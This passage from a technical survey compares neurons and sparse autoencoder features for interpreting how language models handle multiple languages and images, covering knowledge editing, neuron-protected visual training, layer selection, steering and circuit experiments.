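SERAC has by far the largest gap, but a classifier decides when it uses its memory, so its failures on text-only questions are better evidence about the classifier than about where the assistant stores facts. FiNE is a better test, and its gap doesn't follow the overlap between the neuron lists. The gap is 4 points in LLaVA-1.5, where Fu and colleagues describe the overlap as very low, and 12 points in Qwen-VL, where the overlap is much higher than in InstructBLIP.

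Fine-tuning has almost no gap, but it damages other knowledge. Fu and colleagues compared each model's answers to unrelated questions before and after editing, on a similarity scale where 100 means identical. Fine-tuning scored between 1 and 32, and DECODE between 45 and 94. In InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, DECODE scored below 60, so it still changed many unrelated answers.

The strongest evidence against fully separate storage comes from making only one of DECODE's two edits. After editing only the text neurons, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 61% of questions with a photo, and LLaVA-1.5 to 26%. After editing only the photo neurons, LLaVA-1.5 gave it to 64% of text-only questions. InstructBLIP's figure is 87%, but its row in the results nearly duplicates another one and may be a mistake. The top text and photo neurons barely overlap, but both groups can evidently affect the same answer.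 Editing both is still useful because it raised LLaVA-1.5 above 90% on both kinds of question.

Some edits also fail because the top neuron has little to do with the fact. Fu and colleagues tried to edit the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The text neuron they found favored "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so changing it affected words with similar spellings more than knowledge about birds.

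### Protecting language during visual training

Teaching a language model to use images often makes it worse at text. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, tried to prevent this by controlling how much each neuron's weights can change. They first measured importance on 2,048 text-only prompts and 2,048 prompts with images, multiplying the length of a neuron's output weights by its root-mean-square activation. In each layer, the text list is the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 80% of the total importance on text, and the image list is the equivalent for prompts with images. The two lists divide the neurons into four groups:

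| Group | List | Share of neurons | During visual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Text only | About 20% | Frozen |
| Visual | Image only | About 20% | Trained freely |
| Shared | Both | About 45% | Trained, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights |
| Reserve | Neither | About 15% | Trained freely |

The size of the shared group follows mostly from the 80% cutoff, so it is weak evidence that text and images use the same neurons. Each list contains about 65% of the neurons. Two unrelated lists of that length would have 42% of all neurons in common and leave 12% on neither list, which is close to what Jin and colleagues found.

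They tested NeuPAT on six language models. The table gives average scores on 11 text benchmarks, and the last column shows how much of the loss from ordinary visual training NeuPAT recovered.

| Language model | Original | Ordinary visual training | NeuPAT | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.3 | 26.7 | 29.4 | 102% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 45.7 | 39.9 | 45.1 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.0 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 101% |
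| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 39.7 | 43.8 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.8 | 44.5 | 49.3 | 111% |

The 94.5% recovery that Jin and colleagues report is the mean of the last column. Image scores stayed within 0.2 points of those from ordinary training in five models and were 3.3 points higher in Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen3-4B's average score recovered fully with NeuPAT, but some abilities did not. Accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 fell from 64.6% to 50.4% with ordinary training, and NeuPAT brought it back only to 56.4%. The average recovered because other scores ended above their original level. For example, the score on the reasoning benchmark BBH rose from 47.8% to 53.9%.

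Experiments on Qwen3-4B also show how much the choice of neurons matters:

| Treatment of the neurons | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
| All trained freely | 43.9 | 61.0 |
| All frozen | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| Random groups of the same sizes | 46.8 | 59.9 |
| NeuPAT's groups | 49.1 | 61.1 |

Random groups recovered 58% of the lost text ability, so more than half of the benefit comes from restricting the training, regardless of which groups are chosen. Choosing the groups by importance provided the rest and avoided the small loss on images. Freezing every neuron protected text slightly better and lowered image performance by only 2.4 points, which suggests that much of what a model learns in visual training doesn't require changing its feed-forward neurons.

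These experiments support using the groups to guide training, but they don't establish what the neurons do. Jin and colleagues call the groups approximations based on responses, not causal explanations. The image prompts also contain written questions, so a "visual" neuron may partly respond to their wording.

### Language-selective layers in vision-language assistants

The vision-language assistant LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 65% of English questions correctly on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, but only 35% of the same questions in Arabic. To reduce this difference, *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used neuron activity to choose which layers to train.

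They gave the models 100 image-question pairs in parallel translations. For each layer and language l, they calculated R_l, the share of the layer's neurons that were active, and then how much this share varied between languages:

MSD = average over languages of (R_l − R̄)²

where R̄ is the average share. They also measured how many of the neurons active in English were active in each other language. This overlap rose with depth to a peak, and they considered only the layers before it. Of those, they selected the layers with an above-average MSD, which were the first five.

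They trained only these layers, about 16% of the language model's parameters in the 7B models and 12.5% in the 13B ones. The task was to translate questions about images into English. The table gives average accuracy over six languages on MMBench and on MMMB, a similar test.

| Model | MMBench, before | MMBench, after | MMMB, before | MMMB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 55.8 |
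| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.4 | 61.1 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 55.3 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 59.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 47.9 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 53.8 |

Fan and colleagues report average relative gains of 8.0% (3.9 percentage points) for the two LLaVA-1.5 models and 4.0% (2.2 points) for Qwen-VL-Chat. Most of the improvement is in the weakest languages. On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained about 10 points in both Arabic and Turkish, but only about 1 in Chinese and Portuguese, and it lost half a point in English.

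Training randomly chosen layers or all layers gave lower accuracy, so the choice of layers matters. It is less certain that MSD is a good way to choose them, because it compares how many neurons are active, not which ones. If Arabic activated one half of a layer's neurons and Chinese the other half, the MSD would be zero even though the two languages shared no active neurons. The method also excludes late layers in advance, although they contain most of the language-selective neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The first five layers may suit LLaVA-1.5 better because its language model descends from LLaMA-2, which has many language-selective neurons near the input.

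Fan and colleagues found that training five layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B changed how the model used a picture. When asked in Arabic whether a photo contained a horse, the trained model paid more attention to the horse in layers 7 and 11. Neither layer was among the five they trained, so better processing of the question in early layers seems to have helped later layers find the right part of the image. They did not silence individual neurons or test whether the neurons that vary with language also respond to images.

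## Sparse autoencoder features compared with neurons

Silencing or editing a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is likely to affect all of them. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) argued that single neurons are therefore the wrong unit to study. Its best-known example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which learn new units, called features, from a model's activations. For languages and images, features have advantages over neurons, but recent results have made the choice between them less obvious.

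### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes an activation vector x from the model, such as the residual stream at one token, and rebuilds it from a much longer list of features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f contains one activation per feature. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts the weights to lower

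loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. TopK autoencoders instead limit activity by keeping only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders set activations below a learned threshold to zero.

The reason to expect less mixing is a hypothesis called superposition, according to which a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if few of them occur together. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three languages as follows:

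| Language of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Hindi | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Thai | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Both neurons respond to more than one language. An autoencoder can separate the languages with three features, each using one row of the table as its direction. On French text, the dot products of x with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the French feature is active and the reconstruction is exact.

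Features separate concepts less cleanly when the concepts occur together. If a sentence mixes French and Hindi and the model adds their vectors, the French and Hindi features each have an activation of 0.5, and the reconstruction is half as long as the summed vector. The missing half is reconstruction error, which no feature represents.

### Features for one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features tied to single languages in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of ten languages through the models and applied published autoencoders to the residual stream at each layer. Their monolinguality score for feature s and language L is

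ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − average of μ(s, K) over the other nine languages K

where μ is the feature's mean activation on a language. In most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the others. A list of one or two features per layer is much shorter than the hundreds of neurons that LAPE assigns to most languages in Llama-3.1-8B.

A high ν doesn't guarantee that a feature is specific to one language, because the score is a difference between averages. Suppose one feature has a mean activation of 10 on French and Spanish and zero elsewhere, while another has a mean activation of 5 on French alone. Their scores for French are 8.9 and 5, so the shared feature ranks higher. Such sharing occurs in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature is also among the top two for Spanish.

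The score also misses features equivalent to the English neurons that are quiet on English and active on other languages. A feature with a mean activation of 1 on every language except English scores −1 for English and only 0.11 for each of the others. Deng and colleagues left English out of their later experiments because it often behaves differently from other languages.

One experiment tested whether the features for individual languages only detect particular tokens. GPT-4o wrote sentences ending in a noun, and the noun was then replaced with its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more strongly when they followed the start of a Spanish sentence than when they appeared alone, while the French and Korean features activated less strongly. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean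 ones. A feature that detected only Spanish tokens would not behave this way, but the Spanish feature may still be responding to the earlier Spanish words, since attention carries information about them to the noun.

Deng and colleagues then removed each language's top two features by directional ablation. If d is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

x′ = x − (d · x) d

Ablating the direction d removes everything along d, including what other features contribute. If the French feature contributes 3d and another feature contributes 2e, where e also has length 1 and the cosine between d and e is 0.5, the ablation removes 4d, of which d comes from the other feature.

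The ablations raised the loss on the target language much more than on other languages. In some layers, removing both French features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. For Spanish and Japanese, the two effects added up. Deng and colleagues call the French result a synergy between the features, but redundancy could also explain it. If either feature is enough to mark a text as French, the model loses the signal only when both are gone, and ablating one at a time would underestimate their importance.

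*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* searched for language features in the output of the feed-forward blocks instead. Its method, SAE-LAPE, adapts LAPE to features. It keeps features that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in one language, but less than half as often in every other language. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed, an average of 36 for each of 15 languages. Most are in the middle and late layers, as are the model's language-selective neurons. Features that pass can still be shared between languages to some extent. For example, a feature active on 60% of French tokens and 29% of Spanish ones could count as French.

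The language of a text is hard for a sparse autoencoder to represent because it is present throughout the text. The autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B can use only 32 features per token in each layer. A French feature takes up one of those places on most French tokens, so training favors it only if it reduces the error more than a feature for something rarer would.

SAE-LAPE's features are moderately interpretable. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict whether new examples would activate it. Median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall 0.64, which suggests that many descriptions were too narrow. For example, one English feature's description emphasizes filler words and dialogue, and another's emphasizes numbers, dates and proper nouns in formal writing, even though both features had to be active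 in nearly all English texts to be selected.

Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity in that language with relatively little effect on other languages. Strengthening them had little effect on that language but could affect others, as with amplified neurons. Counting how many of each language's features were active in a text identified the text's language about as well as fastText did.

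### Features that languages share

The SAE-LAPE paper used a looser version of the same search to find features shared by several of the 15 languages. Those shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers, like the features for single languages, while those shared by nine or more are mostly in the early and middle layers. Widely shared features don't necessarily encode meaning. For example, a feature that is active in every language except English would count as shared by 14 languages, even though it detects the absence of English.

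*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) starts from grammatical concepts, such as past tense, masculine gender and accusative case. For each concept, it counts how many languages each feature is influential in. In Llama 3 and Aya-23, the counts roughly follow a power law, so many features matter in only a few languages and a small number matter in many. Most concepts have several features that nearly all the languages share.

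This distribution is compatible with low average overlap between languages. If each language used ten features for past tense, two common to all languages and eight unique to it, any two languages would share only 20% of their features, which is about the overlap that Stańczak and colleagues found for grammatical categories in multilingual encoders. An average of 20% could also arise if each pair of languages shared different features, but the power law suggests that there is a common core.

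### Features for pictures and text

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Adly Templeton and others, 2024) described features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. The best-known is for the Golden Gate Bridge. These features resemble the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, but they respond to text, not only to pictures of words.

Such shared features are less common in models that compare images with texts. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) trained autoencoders on the output vectors of four such models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Most features were active almost entirely on either images or texts. But many of their directions lay partly outside the subspace that separates the two modalities, so these features seem to encode some meaning that images and texts share.

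A hypothetical pair of features shows how this is possible. Suppose one axis of the space represents "dog" and another separates images from texts. The feature for pictures of dogs points 0.8 along the dog axis and 0.6 towards images, and the feature for texts about dogs points 0.8 along the dog axis and 0.6 towards texts. The two features are never active on the same input, yet the cosine between them is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Without the modality axis, they would point in the same direction.

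The paper introduces the Bridge Score to find such pairs. The score is high when two features have similar directions and tend to be active together on matching inputs, one on the picture and the other on its caption. Classifying features only by which inputs activate them would label each as specific to one modality and miss the connection.

The split into image and text features may come partly from the autoencoder. If a model places pictures and captions in different regions of its embedding space, a single dog feature would reconstruct both imperfectly, and two features might be more accurate. One could test this by subtracting the average image vector from the image vectors and the average text vector from the text vectors, training autoencoders of several sizes on the results, and counting how many pairs of features merge. The split was also found in the models' final vectors, so it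 doesn't show whether neurons in earlier layers respond to one modality or both.

### Signals that steer and signals that features capture

Features can identify the language of a text without controlling the language of the answer. Qian and Scherrer studied the two separately in Gemma-3-4B, where copying the residual stream at the last token of a prompt begins to switch the output to English between layers 15 and 16. They took r, the average difference between good and bad prompts from their patching experiments, and measured how much of it the 50 top-ranked features could account for:

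R² = 1 − min_β ‖r − Xβ‖² / ‖r‖²

The columns of X are the features' directions, and β contains the weights that fit r best. R² is 1 if some weighted sum of the directions equals r and 0 if r is perpendicular to all of them.

| What r distinguishes | Layer | R² with 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| English from another target | 13 | 0.80 |
| English from another target | 15 | 0.48 |
| English from another target | 16 | 0.54 |
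| English from another target | 17 | 0.76 |
| Two related languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk | 24–25 | 0.91–0.95 |

The features represent the English signal worst at the layers where it first takes effect. Doubling the number of features from 50 to 100 raised R² at layer 15 only to 0.54. Even so, the features account for about half of the signal, whereas 50 random directions in a 2,560-dimensional space would account for about 2%. R² at layer 15 also varies widely (±0.27), and it mostly recovers by layer 17, where patching still switches the output.

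The steering results are stronger evidence. Qian and Scherrer checked by hand which texts activate each feature, then removed the features tied to the original language, added those tied to the intended one, or did both. Copying whole states put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, whereas changing the features left the rate at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention. Quadrupling the strength of the feature changes or using a smaller autoencoder made no difference.

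Reconstruction error could be responsible. At these layers, the error is up to about a tenth as long as the state. If the English signal is only a fifth as long as the state, up to half of it could be in the error, which changing the features cannot affect. Alternatively, the features might have the right directions but the wrong weights. Steering with the part of r that the 50 directions can represent would distinguish these explanations. At layer 16, that part is about 73% as long as r, so if it switched the output to English, the weights would be the likely problem.

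The distinction between related languages shows the opposite pattern: the features capture it well but don't change the output. This is only limited evidence against the features, because there was almost no effect for them to reproduce. Even copying the whole state at that layer switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without an intervention. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that the state at the last token may encode which language is coming while other tokens or components determine it.

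Deng and colleagues' steering method fits this division. It uses language features as a gate that detects the language, and a steering vector to change it. The vector is the difference between the model's average states on the two languages, and it isn't restricted to a few features.

Features did help Qian and Scherrer to separate language from content. They divided the features of the copied state into those active in at least 90% of the examples for a language pair and those specific to particular sentences, then subtracted the sentence-specific ones. This raised similarity to the English reference by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17, where content arrives, and by 18.5 points at layer 28. Removing the same amount from randomly chosen features resulted in lower similarity at every layer, so the effect depended on which features they removed.

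### Circuits made of neurons and circuits made of features

If features divide a model's computation more cleanly than neurons do, fewer of them should be enough to explain a given behavior. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in English, using Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by their estimated importance on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k as a circuit, and replaced all the others with their average activations. On 40 further pairs, they measured m, the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and calculated

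faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

where m_empty is the value when every unit has its average activation. If m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 when everything is averaged and 3.65 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged the circuit and left everything else intact, which should bring the same ratio close to zero if the circuit contains all the units that matter.

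Earlier comparisons favored features partly because they counted the elements of the feed-forward block's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the elements of the block's hidden layer, where an activation function acts on each element separately, and neuron circuits became about 100 times smaller. When they estimated importance with the linearized gradient method that they also used for antonyms, neuron circuits became about as small as feature circuits, and about 200 neurons reproduced the behavior almost perfectly.

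The test did not put features at an obvious disadvantage, because a circuit could include an autoencoder's entire error as a unit. The quality of the autoencoders could be questioned, since they came from Llama Scope, a collection whose wider autoencoders had low reconstruction fidelity in Qian and Scherrer's experiments. However, additional tests on two Gemma 2 models with other autoencoders supported the same conclusion.

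One grammatical task in English can't establish that neurons are as good a unit as features for studying multilingual behavior. Repeating the test on the French, German, Dutch and Finnish agreement sentences from Mueller and colleagues would show whether a circuit found in one language works in the others, and whether neurons or features transfer better.

### The renewed case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is positive for French and negative for cars could count as two clean poles. Counting poles suits the English neurons with negative activations,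 but it makes neurons look less mixed than counting whole neurons would.

On this account, most neurons that seem polysemantic first detected one concept and then expanded to related ones. Cammarata's example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The CLIP neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip could have developed in a similar way.

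Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, so it doesn't establish how often neurons mix languages. Cammarata doesn't think the question matters much, but the choice determines the result of a study of multilingual neurons. Researchers would classify a neuron for the same idiom in French and Spanish as clean if they counted meanings, but as shared if they counted languages.

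*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, its output weights, even if many unrelated inputs activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

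The words "at once" matter because a neuron could promote the token "Gift" both in English headlines about presents and in German sentences about poison, which is what "Gift" means in German. The neuron would have one consistent effect on the output but serve unrelated concepts in the two languages. The finding weakens the claim that neurons have uninterpretable effects, but neither the 1% nor Cammarata's 90% measures how often a neuron combines languages, or text with images.

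*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, provides more detailed evidence. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert blocks to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one far more influential than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The figure for SAE-LAPE's features was 75%, but the two tests used different models, texts and ways of writing descriptions. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

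The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, which don't divide their feed-forward blocks into experts. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, but a complete explanation of one of their predictions requires more neurons.

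This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons. Choosing between "is" and "are" requires only the activity that affects that choice, while keeping the loss low requires all the activity that helps to predict any next token. A model whose complete computation involves hundreds of thousands of neurons can still have a small circuit for one task.

### Reconstruction error, selectivity and cost

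Neurons have no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model. Features do, and it varies greatly between published autoencoders. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity as

fidelity = 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖

at the last token of their prompts:

| Model | Autoencoders | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma Scope 2 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen-Scope | 0.45–0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 0.26–0.55 |

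At a fidelity of 0.26, the reconstruction error is 74% as long as the state itself. Qian and Scherrer found no feature in Llama tied exclusively to one language, and they did not try to steer with its features. They measured fidelity only at the end of a prompt, and the same autoencoders may do better on ordinary text. Still, the failure to find a language-exclusive feature in Llama may be due more to the autoencoder than to the model.

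An autoencoder's features also depend on its training text. The Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2, which Deng and colleagues and SAE-LAPE both used, were trained mainly on English. Such training does little to reward features for distinctions that appear only in Thai or Korean, and average fidelity could be high even if reconstructions in those languages are poor. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* reports a useful check, which measures how well Llama 3 predicts text in each of nine languages when reconstructions replace its residual stream.

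However, features have broader coverage than neurons, because autoencoders on the residual stream can capture what attention heads add to it, including signals for the output language or script. A study of feed-forward neurons can miss these signals because the neurons contain only what their own blocks compute.

It is harder to say whether features or neurons are more selective, because most experiments intervene on them in different ways. Verma and colleagues tested both in the same models and found that features were no more robust than neurons to romanized or shuffled text. Even a clearly labeled feature can be hard to change without affecting others, as with the safety features in Llama and Qwen whose directions are similar to those of language features. To compare features and neurons fairly, researchers would remove each set separately from the same layers until both removals reduced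 performance in French by the same amount, then compare the effects on Spanish, English and unrelated tasks.

Neurons also take much less compute to obtain. Each autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features and works on vectors with 2,048 elements, so its encoder and decoder together have about 537 million weights. The autoencoders for all 16 layers have 8.6 billion, about seven times as many as Llama itself. However, they describe each token with at most 512 active features across all layers, whereas OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, needs about 45,000 neurons per token to stay within inneratom-ai's limit. The two figures allow different amounts of error, but the gap helps to explain why researchers train autoencoders despite the extra computation.

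Practical uses may not require training a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. Using these neurons to steer the models' behavior worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.
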